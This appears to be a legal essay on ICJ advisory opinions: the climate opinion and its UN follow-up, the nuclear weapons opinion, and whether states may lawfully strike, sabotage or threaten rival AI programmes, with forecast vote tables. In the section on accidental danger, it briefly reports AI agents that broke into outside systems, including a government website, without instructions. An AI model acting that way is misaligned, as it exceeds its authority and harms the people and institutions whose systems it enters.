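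All fourteen judges who took part voted for the opinion, including the American, Chinese and French judges. So did Tomka, who had voted against answering on Chagos, and Sebutinde, who had voted against answering on Israel's occupation.

### The argument that the climate treaties are enough

The main legal dispute was whether three treaties displace all other law on climate change: the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Several high emitters argued that they do, under the principle that a specific rule takes precedence over a general one (*lex specialis*). Margaret Taylor, the US State Department's legal adviser, told the judges that the treaties expressed most clearly what states had agreed to. China's lawyer, Ma Xinmin, asked them to treat the UN climate negotiations as the main channel for addressing climate change.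 Saudi Arabia also wanted the Court to keep to the treaties.

The argument mattered because the treaties let governments decide much for themselves. Under the Paris Agreement, each state sets its own emissions target and can withdraw with a year's notice. If the treaties were the only relevant law, a state that left them would have no duty to protect the climate.

The judges rejected the argument that the climate treaties displace the rest of international law, a result that IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) calls crucial. They said that a specific rule displaces a general one only if the two conflict or states meant one to exclude the other. They found no such conflict. The treaties' preambles refer to other rules, and governments that wanted to exclude those rules could have said so when they negotiated the text.

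Some participants also argued that the customary duty to prevent environmental harm covers only direct damage across a border. The duty goes back to a 1941 arbitration over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, and climate change causes harm less directly. In response, the judges cited the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which said that states must also respect the environment of areas beyond national control. Four of the great powers had voted against asking for that opinion, but almost thirty years later it helped establish a duty that covers their emissions.

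The emitters won some points. The Court held that the "polluter pays" principle was not part of the law it had to apply. It limited its answer on legal consequences to wrongful acts, although some participants wanted it to cover lawful acts that cause serious damage. It also left open when the duties began. That matters greatly to countries that industrialised early, because about 58 per cent of emissions since industrialisation came before 1990.

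The Court carefully avoided naming countries when it distinguished rich states from poor ones. It placed highly developed states with large historical emissions at one end of a range, the least developed states at the other, and states that have developed considerably since 1992 between them. Some states in this middle group "now contribute significantly" to global emissions. That description plainly fits China, but the Court did not say so.

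### What states have to do

The customary duty is one of due diligence. A state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm, but it does not break the duty just because harm occurs. For the climate, the judges called the standard "stringent" because the science leaves no doubt about the risk. A government must have laws that can achieve deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions, apply them to private companies as well as public bodies, and enforce them. The Court expects more from states with more money and technical capacity.

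The opinion sets no numerical standard for these obligations. A government accused of doing too little can reply that its measures were reasonable in its circumstances, and the opinion gives no formula for testing that reply.

The Paris Agreement commits its parties to holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In decisions of 2021 and 2023, the parties resolved to aim for 1.5°C. The Court treated those decisions as an agreement about what the treaty means, which makes 1.5°C its primary temperature goal. Each state's target must therefore represent its highest possible ambition, and all the targets together must be capable of meeting that goal.

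Russia disputes this, and told the General Assembly in May 2026 that 1.5°C was "an ambitious political goal, but in no way a legally binding threshold". Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg, who campaigned for the opinion with World's Youth for Climate Justice, reply that the Court did not impose a new limit and only held states to what they had agreed to pursue. Russia is right in the narrow sense that no state breaks the law simply because warming exceeds 1.5°C, which the IPCC thinks is more likely than not to happen before 2040 even if emissions are very low. But a party to the Paris Agreement can break the law by setting a target that does not contribute adequately to the goal.

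### Leaving the Paris Agreement

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, a year after giving notice, and President Trump has said it will leave the Framework Convention too. It no longer has to submit targets under the agreement, but the customary duties to prevent harm and to co-operate still apply to it because they apply to all states.

According to the Court, a state that complies with the climate treaties probably also meets most of its customary duties. A state outside the treaties can meet those duties by co-operating with the parties in an equivalent way, but it must show that its policies are good enough. A state that leaves is in a worse legal position than one that stays and complies, because it loses a convenient way of showing that it has acted lawfully.

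In practice this poses little risk to the United States, because no court has general jurisdiction over claims that the country has broken a customary duty.

The other great powers are somewhat more exposed to lawsuits. The Court held that greenhouse gas emissions can count as pollution of the sea under the law of the sea convention. Britain, France, China and Russia have all joined that convention, so an island state could try to sue one of them under it. Winning would be harder, and China refused to take part when the Philippines sued it under the convention in 2013.

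### What a claim for damage would need

The opinion does not say that any state owes another money. It sets out what a state would have to prove in order to claim:

1. The conduct belongs to the state it is suing. Emissions by a private company do not automatically count, but a government's failure to regulate the company can.
2. That conduct broke a legal duty. Emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself. Altiorem's *The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change* points to the passage that matters most to oil producers, in which the Court said that producing fossil fuels, licensing exploration or subsidising the industry may amount to a wrongful act if the state fails to take appropriate action to protect the climate.
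3. The claimant suffered an injury.
4. A "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link connects the breach to the injury.

If a claimant proves all this, the responsible state owes full reparation, which can mean restoring what it damaged, paying compensation or making a formal acknowledgement.

The judges held that a state can be responsible for climate harm even though every state contributed to it, and that an injured state can pursue each responsible state separately. They also held that the duties are owed *erga omnes*, so even an uninjured state can demand that a breach stop.

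The causal link is the hardest part to prove. Suppose a cyclone destroys a harbour in Vanuatu. Vanuatu would have to show how much climate change had worsened the storm, and then how much of that came from the unlawful part of one country's emissions. The Court said only that judges must assess such links case by case, and it could hardly have said more without facts about a particular harbour or state.

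### How the Assembly followed up

Vanuatu presented a draft follow-up resolution in January 2026. The United States tried to have it withdrawn, according to Ada Derana's *UN votes to support strong action on climate change*. That failed, but eleven rounds of consultations changed the text considerably. Newswav's *UN General Assembly backs world court climate ruling, US among nations opposing* attributes the changes to governments that put national security or industry ahead of the climate.

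The main loss was a strong system for monitoring states. A statement from a campaign group, Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026), says that early drafts contained a "robust follow-up process" that was later dropped. The text published by the United Nations instead asks the Secretary-General to report on "ways to advance compliance". He must do so within existing resources, without prejudice to states' legal positions and "without implying any determination of responsibility". This lets him describe gaps in global action but not say that a particular state has broken the law.

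The report is due in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and the Assembly will take up the subject again a year later. Vishal Prasad, who directs the Pacific students' group that started the campaign, told the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* that the report would assess compliance with the opinion. The resolution's wording does not support his claim, and Vanuatu itself assured the Assembly that the resolution assigned no responsibility to any state.

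Four last-minute amendments would have weakened or changed the text further. Saudi Arabia wanted to replace the call on states to comply with their obligations "as identified by the Court" with a call to take the Court's views into account "as appropriate". The Assembly rejected this change, which would have made the opinion optional, by 97 votes to 34, with 26 abstentions. It also voted 100 to 33 against Kuwait's attempt to delete the later debate.

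The other two amendments, on climate finance and the move away from fossil fuels, did better, losing a joint vote by 91 to 53. Shetye and colleagues, who opposed both, concede that the complaint about finance had "real political force". Egypt, India and Pakistan objected that the resolution asked developing countries to act without mentioning the money that rich countries had promised them. The small island states, which need that money more than most, voted with Vanuatu because they did not want to renegotiate the Paris Agreement in the Assembly.

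On 20 May 2026 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/263 by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. China voted in favour and France was a co-sponsor, so the great powers did not act as a bloc. Türkiye and Ethiopia, the hosts of the next two UN climate summits, abstained.

The American delegate complained that the resolution treated the opinion as "irrefutably authoritative", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. She also said that the Court's reading of the law would interfere with each state's right to manage its energy policy. Her first complaint overstates what the Assembly did, since the resolution calls the opinion "an authoritative contribution" to clarifying existing law. Her second is a real legal disagreement, but it is hard to reconcile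 with the duty to prevent harm that the United States successfully invoked against Canada in the smelter case.

Northeastern University School of Law describes the resolution as a statement of what states believe the law requires of them. Such statements have some legal weight because customary law depends partly on what states accept as law. Voting against the resolution records a government's disagreement, which may be one reason the United States voted against it rather than abstaining.

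Island states had asked what happens to a country if the sea covers all its land. The judges answered in one sentence that losing one element of statehood "would not necessarily" end it. The Assembly went further, as it had over Chagos, and affirmed "the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise". Green (2026), in *The Power of ‘Constructive Misreading’*, points out that this greatly exceeds what the Court had said. He adds that the Court's brevity led two judges to write at greater length and a third, Tomka, to issue a very critical declaration. The unanimous vote on the opinion therefore hid some disagreement, and the judges avoided more of it by saying little.

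### Judges who have used the opinion

In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights decided a case about ten oil exploration licences that Norway had granted in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic, another environmental group and six young Norwegians had brought the case. The judges cited the ICJ's opinion when they set out what a government must assess before it allows oil or gas production, including the emissions from burning the fuel abroad. Norway won anyway, because it could still make that assessment before production began.

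A Dutch court went further in January 2026. It ruled that the Netherlands had violated the human rights of people on Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, by doing too little to protect them from climate change and by treating them worse than people in the European part of the country. The judges drew on the opinion along with other sources. They gave the government eighteen months to put binding emissions targets into law.

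Each court's power over the government concerned came from the European Convention on Human Rights, which both countries had joined long before, and not from the opinion. Russia left the convention in 2022, so Britain and France are now the only great powers that are parties to it. Campaigners in those two countries can use the opinion in much the same way, and lawyers are preparing to do so. ClientEarth (2026) has published notes that sort the opinion's most useful passages by the type of case they might support. In the United States, China and Russia, a claimant would have to find a domestic court willing to apply the opinion against its own government.

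### What a general question gains and loses

The table compares the climate proceeding with the three that named a state.

| Opinion | Vote to request it | Judges' vote on the main finding | Vote on the follow-up resolution | Deadline the Assembly set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's wall | 90–8 | 14–1 | 150–6 | None |
| Chagos Islands | 94–15 | 13–1 | 116–6 | Six months, for Britain |
| Israel's occupation | 87–26 | 11–4 | 124–14 | Twelve months, for Israel |
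| Climate change | Consensus | 14–0 | 141–8 | None |

A general question clearly helps with the request and with the judges, but much less after the opinion is issued. The follow-up resolution on the wall won more votes than the one on climate, even though it targeted a single state with a powerful ally. Most governments could demand that Israel take down its wall without changing their own policies, whereas a government that voted for the climate resolution was calling for changes in its own energy policy. The number of co-sponsors on climate fell from 132 for the request to 63 for the follow-up.

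The bigger loss is that nobody can point to a state that has failed to do what the Court told it to. Britain missed a deadline over Chagos, but emitters have no deadline to meet. The law of the sea chamber could also rely on findings about Britain itself. A court that uses the climate opinion against a government still has to decide what that government should have done, whether it did it and what damage followed.

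In return, the climate opinion is useful in far more places than the Chagos opinion, which concerns one territory. Judges in any country can use it, and a government that argued its case in The Hague and lost cannot easily say that the Court did not hear its arguments. The general question was probably the right choice for a problem that many states cause together, since a request about American or Chinese emissions alone would have had much less chance of passing and would have left out every other emitter.

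The choice is harder when one state's conduct is the problem. A sponsor could ask a general question first and about the particular state later, as the Assembly did when it built its 2024 request on the Court's earlier opinions about Israel. The named state would object that it had never consented, but the judges would already have stated the law, possibly with a judge from that state in the majority.

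## What the Court has said about force, and what a preventive strike would add

The General Assembly asked the Court one general question about force in its 1994 request on nuclear weapons. The Court's July 1996 answer is the closest precedent for an opinion on preventive strikes against AI programmes, because the same few UN Charter rules govern both subjects.

### The ban on force and the exceptions to it

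Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids UN members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter makes two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state may also consent to foreign force on its own territory, for example by inviting an ally to help it fight rebels.

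In 1996 the International Court of Justice confirmed that force used in self-defence must be necessary to respond to the attack and proportionate to it, whatever weapon the state uses. The state must also immediately report its actions to the Security Council. In 2003, in Iran's case against the United States over attacks on oil platforms, the Court added that necessity is an objective test, so a government's sincere belief that force was necessary is not enough.

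The term "armed attack" is also narrower than "force". In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice reserved it for the gravest uses of force. Arming rebels in another country could be unlawful force without being an armed attack, so a state can be the victim of unlawful force and still have no right to use force in return. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force.

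### Before the attack

Ukraine has been fighting in self-defence since Russia invaded in February 2022. Few governments dispute its right to respond to an attack that has already happened, but governments disagree about whether a state may strike first.

Anticipatory self-defence means force against an attack that is said to be imminent. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, sent away UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. Israel evidently saw the legal risk in striking first, because it initially told the Security Council that Egyptian forces had moved before its own.

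Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 was a preventive strike. The reactor was not yet running, and Israel argued that Iraq would eventually use it to make atomic bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Of the three examples, Osirak most closely resembles a strike on an AI programme, because Israel attacked a programme whose dangers were still years away.

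The traditional test of imminence is older than the Charter. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that such an act could be justified only by a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

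Governments that accept anticipatory self-defence say that Article 51 preserved this older right by calling self-defence "inherent". Opponents, including many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, point to the words "if an armed attack occurs" in the same article. Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, accepted the right in 2005, but only against imminent threats. He said states had to take more distant threats to the Security Council.

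Some officials have tried to loosen the test. The United States announced in 2002 that it would adapt the idea of imminence to terrorists and rogue states. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that a government should also consider how likely and how serious the attack was, and whether there would be another chance to prevent it. The last factor is the most useful to a state that wants to strike an AI programme.

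### What the Court has left open

The Court has avoided ruling on anticipatory self-defence. In the 1986 judgment it said that both sides had argued only about attacks that had already taken place, so it expressed no view on imminent ones. It did the same in 2005 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda. Uganda had sent its army deep into Congo in 1998 and told the judges it was responding to earlier attacks by rebels based there.

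But the judges in 2005 were unsympathetic to preventive force. A document from Uganda's high command listed five reasons for keeping troops in Congo, and the judges observed that only one concerned something that had already happened. The rest were "essentially preventative", such as stopping Sudan from using Congolese territory against Uganda. The Court held that Article 51 does not let a state use force "to protect perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits, and reminded states that they could go to the Security Council instead.

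This did not settle whether a state may strike first against an imminent attack, since Uganda had not claimed that right. But it suggests that the Court would be very unlikely to accept force against a danger that was not imminent.

The judges were equally strict about evidence. Uganda relied on military intelligence reports that were unsigned, undated or missing an explanation of how officers had obtained the information, and the Court gave them no weight. A government that bombed an AI laboratory because of secret intelligence would need to give the judges better evidence, which it might be unwilling to disclose.

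### The nuclear weapons opinion

The 1994 request grew out of a campaign called the World Court Project. Peace and Health Blog (2026) names its leaders as two lawyers' associations, the International Peace Bureau and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Fourteen judges took part in the opinion, because one had died during the proceeding. They gave six answers:

| Answer | Vote |
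|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No rule comprehensively bans it | 11–3 |
| It is unlawful if it violates Article 2(4) and does not meet the requirements of Article 51 | Unanimous |
| It must also comply with the law of armed conflict | Unanimous |
| It would "generally" violate that law, but the Court cannot decide about an extreme case of self-defence | 7–7, with the President's casting vote |
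| States must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

Opponents of nuclear weapons had argued that customary law banned their use, since nobody had used one in war for fifty years. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, the judges found states "profoundly divided" over what this restraint meant. The General Assembly had passed many resolutions asking for a ban, but the nuclear powers and their allies still openly relied on deterrence.

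Most of the argument, then and since, has been about the fifth answer. The law of armed conflict requires soldiers to distinguish between civilians and military targets and forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The Court thought nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these rules, but it did not think either side had proved its case about every possible use. The nuclear powers had suggested that a small weapon might be lawful, for example against warships at sea, but none had described the precise circumstances or shown that the war would not escalate. Their opponents had not shown that every use would necessarily break the law.

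The judges then said that they could not ignore "the fundamental right of every State to survival", or the policy of deterrence that many states had followed for decades. They concluded that they could not say whether a state may use the bomb, or threaten to, "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" when it might otherwise cease to exist. (The President, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, broke the tie in favour of this answer.)

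Each judge had to accept or reject the general finding and the refusal to decide as a single answer, so the seven-seven vote does not show how many were for or against the bomb. Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, who also cast the only three votes against the second answer, voted no because they thought the Court should have condemned nuclear weapons outright. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, thought some uses could be lawful. Higgins, who would later criticise the wall opinion, objected that a court should not answer an important legal question by saying it does not know.

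The passage about survival offers a government planning a preventive strike less support than it appears to. The judges tied survival to self-defence "in accordance with Article 51", and they were unsure only about which weapons a state might use when it was already entitled to defend itself. They did not suggest that fear for its survival gives a state that entitlement, and their unanimous third answer supports the opposite view.

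### How governments and campaigners used the opinion

Britain said the opinion required no change in its nuclear policy. It later borrowed the Court's wording, promising to use its weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence". British governments added that these circumstances included defending NATO allies, whereas the Court had mentioned only a state whose own survival was at stake. In its policy papers, Britain thus treated the Court's refusal to decide as something close to permission.

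Campaigners stretched the opinion in the other direction. *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, begins by saying that the Court ruled nuclear weapons "generally illegal". The Court's finding applied to threatening or using them, and it declined to say that possessing them was in itself an unlawful threat.

The opinion has had a mixed record in court. In 1999 a Scottish judge acquitted three women who had thrown equipment from a barge serving Britain's nuclear submarines into a loch. They had argued, relying partly on the opinion, that they were preventing a crime. In 2001 Scotland's highest criminal court held that the judge was wrong. It found that the rules the women relied on applied in armed conflict, and that Britain's peacetime deployment of its submarines was not an unlawful threat.

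The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, based its 2014 lawsuits on the duty to negotiate. It sued all nine nuclear-armed states, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the case against Britain, and the President's casting vote again decided it.

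The opinion's clearest success was to supply language for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017. The treaty's preamble repeats the duty to negotiate almost word for word. It also adopts the Court's finding that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but drops "generally", so that "any" use would be unlawful. The treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has. In the two decades after the opinion, it is hard to find a nuclear power that changed its plans because of it.

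### The proposal to threaten AI programmes

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect that no great power would let a rival build it alone and dominate everyone else. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, so neither would race ahead.

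The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear stand-off. The means range from covert interference to bombs. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarises them as cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that AI training needs.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they advocate attacking anyone and say they are describing incentives that states already have. That is partly fair, but they also suggest ways to make the deterrence stable, and stable deterrence needs threats that the other side believes.

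The idea has since reached mainstream American defence research. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, makes the report sound more favourable to strikes than it is. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes a passage in which the report's writer, Jacob Stokes, calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

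The law treats the main methods quite differently:

| Method | Is it force? | Is the rival's programme an armed attack, or an imminent one? | Best argument for legality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing a data centre | Yes | Almost certainly not | It is the last chance to save the state |
| Cyber-sabotage that destroys equipment | Probably | Almost certainly not | The damage is too limited to count as force |
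| Covertly degrading a training run | Probably not | Almost certainly not, but this matters only if the sabotage is force | No rule forbids sabotage as such |

### Bombing a data centre

Bombing a data centre on another state's territory is a use of force even if a private company owns the building and nobody dies. The attacker would therefore need a right of self-defence, but it would struggle to identify an armed attack to defend against.

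In *Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute post based on their 2024 book chapter, the American law professors Corn and Jensen call it "extremely unlikely" that China's development of AI could count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. Their conclusion fits the Court's 1986 holding that no general rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. If a state may lawfully build up its army, training an AI model can hardly count as an armed attack on another state.

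The best reply is that superintelligence would make waiting pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect states to sabotage projects they see as "imminent threats to their survival". If a rival's system could disable a country's weapons and communications within hours of completion, the country could no longer use its right of self-defence by the time an armed attack occurred. Its government might therefore argue that the last moment to act was before the rival finished training, citing Bethlehem's test and the Court's words about survival.

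This is a serious argument, and the law has no easy answer to a danger that really works like that. But it treats the last chance to stop a programme as the last chance to stop an attack, when the rival may never have planned one. And if America and China are both close to superintelligence, the argument gives each the same reason to bomb the other. A right of self-defence that lets either side start the war does little to restrain force.

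The attacker would also have to prove necessity, meaning that no measure short of bombing would work. According to the CNAS report, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Necessity would be hard to prove while such a channel is open.

The closest recent comparison is the attacks on Iran in June 2025. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and missile sites, and the United States then struck three nuclear sites. Both invoked Article 51. Israel had a better case than an attacker of an AI programme would have. Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024, so Israel could at least argue that it was continuing an existing armed conflict, and Iran had also enriched uranium to near weapons grade. But American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb, so the claim of an imminent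 nuclear attack rested on what Iran might be able to do rather than on any decision it had made.

The Security Council, which had condemned the 1981 attack on Osirak, did not condemn those attacks, but the United States had taken part in them and could have vetoed any resolution. Many other governments called them unlawful. The law has probably not changed, though a state that wants to strike first can now cite a more recent example than Osirak.

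### When the danger is an accident

Some supporters of strikes fear losing control of AI more than they fear a rival's intentions. Article 51 offers even less support for a strike based on this fear. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), van Benthem's post on the *European Journal of International Law* blog EJIL: Talk!, lists several cases from 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside systems without instructions, including an Australian government website. So far these have involved companies, or a company and a government. In the Ugandan case, the Court refused to attribute rebel attacks to Congo without proof that the Congolese state was involved. A runaway model at a private laboratory would raise the same problem of attribution, as well as the question of whether its actions were an armed attack at all.

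States could get around this by agreeing to strikes in advance. Article XII of the draft treaty against superintelligence from *If Anyone Builds It* asserts that self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter "may require pre-emptive actions". A similar draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy had failed.

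Such a treaty might supply the consent that makes force on its members' territory lawful, although a member facing a strike would presumably claim to have withdrawn its consent. The treaty would not change the law for states outside it, because a group of countries cannot lawfully agree among themselves to bomb another one, and under Article 103 of the Charter, members' duties under the Charter override those under any other treaty. A great power that refused to join would be the most likely target and would have the strongest legal complaint.

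### Whether a data centre is a lawful target

Once fighting starts, the law of armed conflict also applies, and whether a building is a military objective becomes a separate legal question. This question arose in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf during the war with Iran. The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the centres served military customers, civilian ones or both. Just Security explains that the law of armed conflict governed these strikes on the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain whether or not Iran had any right to use force there.

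Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) concludes that a commercial data centre that supports military AI may in some circumstances become a military objective. The attacker must still take precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians, which could be difficult if the target belongs to a large cloud provider. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes as thoroughly integrated into Russian life.

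Ukraine was already defending itself against an invasion, so it had to justify only its choice of target. A state that bombed a rival's AI programme in peacetime would also have to justify starting the war. A data centre training a model for future military use would be harder to classify as a military objective than one already helping an army find targets.

### Sabotage that destroys equipment

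The Court has never ruled on whether a cyberattack can count as force. But in 1996 it said that the Charter's rules apply "regardless of the weapons employed", which suggests that the damage matters more than the means. It would be odd to treat the bombing of a data centre as force but not a cyberattack that did the same damage.

The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Corn and Jensen note that many people think it was a use of force, but that no state has ever said so. I would not put much weight on this silence, because victims often hide such attacks and attackers rarely admit to them, so nobody has had to take a legal position. A saboteur could still argue from it that states tolerate limited physical damage to a dangerous programme.

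If the sabotage does count as force, the attacker needs an armed attack to justify it, and there is none, just as in the case of bombing. The victim's right to respond is less certain. Under the Court's 1986 reasoning, wrecking some equipment could be unlawful force but fall short of an armed attack, in which case the victim could not lawfully respond with missiles. Under the American view, the victim could. Two nuclear powers could therefore disagree about whether one of them had a right to go to war.

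### Quietly spoiling a training run

Covert interference that leaves a rival with a worse model without breaking anything is the easiest method to defend. Corn and Jensen think that most operations of this kind would fall below the threshold of force, so the attacker would not need to claim self-defence. They add that international law has no rule against sabotage as such, just as it has none against spying.

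International law prohibits a state from coercing another over matters that the other is free to decide for itself, and whether to develop AI is normally such a matter. Corn and Jensen argue that whether sabotage counts as coercion depends on the saboteur's purpose. Trying to dictate China's policy may be coercion, while carefully limited interference with its progress may not be.

This distinction is a problem for the deterrence proposal, because the sabotage that deters best is also the most likely to break the rule. A state that sabotages a rival's project to teach it not to try again is trying to change the rival's policy. That looks much more like coercion than secretly delaying the project, which the state can say left the rival free to carry on.

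Sovereignty may be a further obstacle. Van Benthem explains that an operation can violate it by infringing a state's territorial integrity or by interfering with inherently governmental functions. She suggests it may matter whether a state treats its AI systems as critical infrastructure, as Britain has treated data centres since 2024. Britain, however, is also the best-known sceptic of the rule, and its government does not accept that sovereignty alone prohibits a cyber operation that involves no coercion.

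A state whose sabotage broke one of these lesser rules could still plead necessity, the defence that Israel failed to establish for its wall. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, but it might excuse interference below the level of force. A state that fears losing control of superintelligence could make a fairly credible plea, unless it had contributed to the danger itself. That condition would probably rule out the United States and China, whose companies are racing to build the technology.

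### Whether the threat alone is unlawful

Article 2(4) bans threats as well as force, so deterrence can be unlawful even if no strike takes place. In 1996 the Court said that a threat is unlawful whenever the force threatened would be. It gave the example of threatening force to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". A warning that a rival must stop training its models or lose its data centres fits that description closely.

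A government could avoid the problem by saying nothing and letting the rival work out that its data centres are vulnerable, since the Court did not treat having a weapon as a threat in itself. But the Court observed that deterrence works only if the intention to use the weapon is credible. A government that made its warning clearer to strengthen the deterrent would therefore strengthen the legal case against itself.

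Supporters of the proposal can answer that the Court declined to condemn nuclear deterrence in 1996. The comparison is weaker than the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction implies, because under the AI proposal a state would threaten to strike a rival for doing research. The nuclear powers told the Court that they would use their weapons in self-defence, which at least in principle means after an attack or when one is imminent.

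## Asking the Court about strikes on AI programmes

No state, scholar or campaign appears to have proposed that the General Assembly ask the Court about strikes on AI programmes, so any account of such a request, including its wording and effect, is a forecast.

### The closest existing proposals

Russia and Belarus have sought an opinion on unauthorised force since 1999, when they first raised the idea in the Assembly's Special Committee on the Charter, according to the United Nations' *Draft report* (2019). They want the Court to state the legal consequences when states use force without the Security Council's authorisation, "except in the exercise of the right to self-defence". That exception excludes almost all preventive strikes, because a government that strikes first nearly always claims self-defence.

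The committee has never agreed to the proposal. The United Nations' *Draft report* (2024) records the complaint that the question is too poorly defined to answer meaningfully. One delegation also pointed out that the Assembly could use the question to ask about Russia's own invasion of Ukraine, and a sponsor replied that the question was generic. The proposal was still before the committee in February 2026, according to the United Nations' list of documents (2026).

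Mexico and Brazil have raised the more relevant question of how the right of self-defence in Article 51 relates to the ban on force in Article 2(4) in the same committee. The committee's report shows that they are asking for a discussion, not an advisory opinion (United Nations, 2025).

The nearest proposal on AI is in *Autonomous weapons* (2025), an article in a postgraduate journal at the University of Aberdeen. It suggests that the Court rule, in a lawsuit or an advisory opinion, on weapons that operate without human decisions. Such a ruling would address how states may fight with AI, not whether they may attack a rival for developing it.

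After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the American advocacy group DAWN wrote to governments asking for an emergency special session of the UN General Assembly. DAWN's *Emergency Special Session on the US-Israeli War Against Iran* (2026) called for the Assembly to declare the attack a war of aggression but did not suggest going to the Court.

### Three ways to word the question

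A sponsor could ask about preventive force in general, about AI programmes only, or about a strike that has already happened.

| Question | Possible wording | Main objection | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | What are states' obligations concerning the threat or use of force against civilian technology in another state to prevent a future danger, and what follows from a breach? | Too abstract | The Court restates the Charter and adds little |
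| AI only | The same, but about facilities that develop or run artificial intelligence | The technology and its dangers are too uncertain | The Court declines to decide where a state's survival is at stake |
| After a strike | What are the legal consequences, for all states and the UN, of the attack on a named facility? | The attacker has not consented, and the facts are secret | The answer comes too late |

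The objection that the question is too general should fail in The Hague, since the judges answered an equally abstract question about nuclear weapons. The word "civilian" is a bigger problem. It would attract votes, but an attacker would say that the data centre it bombed was partly military, and the judges might then limit their answer to purely civilian sites. The ban on starting a war applies whatever the target is used for, so a careful sponsor would leave the word out of the question and mention civilian technology only in the preamble.

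The AI question is closer to the sponsor's real concern, but governments could use it to argue about how dangerous AI is. Participants in the climate proceeding agreed on the science, whereas no account of the risks of superintelligence is as widely accepted. A great power could tell the judges that AI is a unique threat that the old rules do not fit. The judges might also begin by noting that no rule specifically protects AI facilities. That would be true but unimportant, because the Charter protects a state's whole territory. Even so, the remark would be easy to quote out of context.

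A question about an actual strike would produce the most useful findings. The judges could find that a named state had broken the law and owed reparation, and could say what other states had to do. But the attacker could withhold its intelligence and then complain that the judges had decided without it. If the strike was covert sabotage, the request's sponsor might not be able to show who did it.

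The best plan is probably to ask the general question before any strike and keep the specific one in reserve.

### A forecast of the vote

Suppose 60 members abstain and 12 are absent. The other 121 vote, so the request passes with 61 votes. Assuming only 12 absences is cautious, because more absences would lower the number of votes needed. Between 19 and 27 members missed each of the votes on the Israeli and Chagos requests.

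Members also cast 121 votes on the nuclear weapons request in 1994, and the first scenario in the table borrows that result.

The figures below are judgements based on earlier votes and could easily be wrong by 15 in either direction.

| Scenario | For | Against | Abstaining | Absent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question, United States and China both opposed | 78 | 43 | 60 | 12 | Passes, but three short of two thirds |
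| General question, China in favour | 95 | 28 | 52 | 18 | Passes with two thirds |
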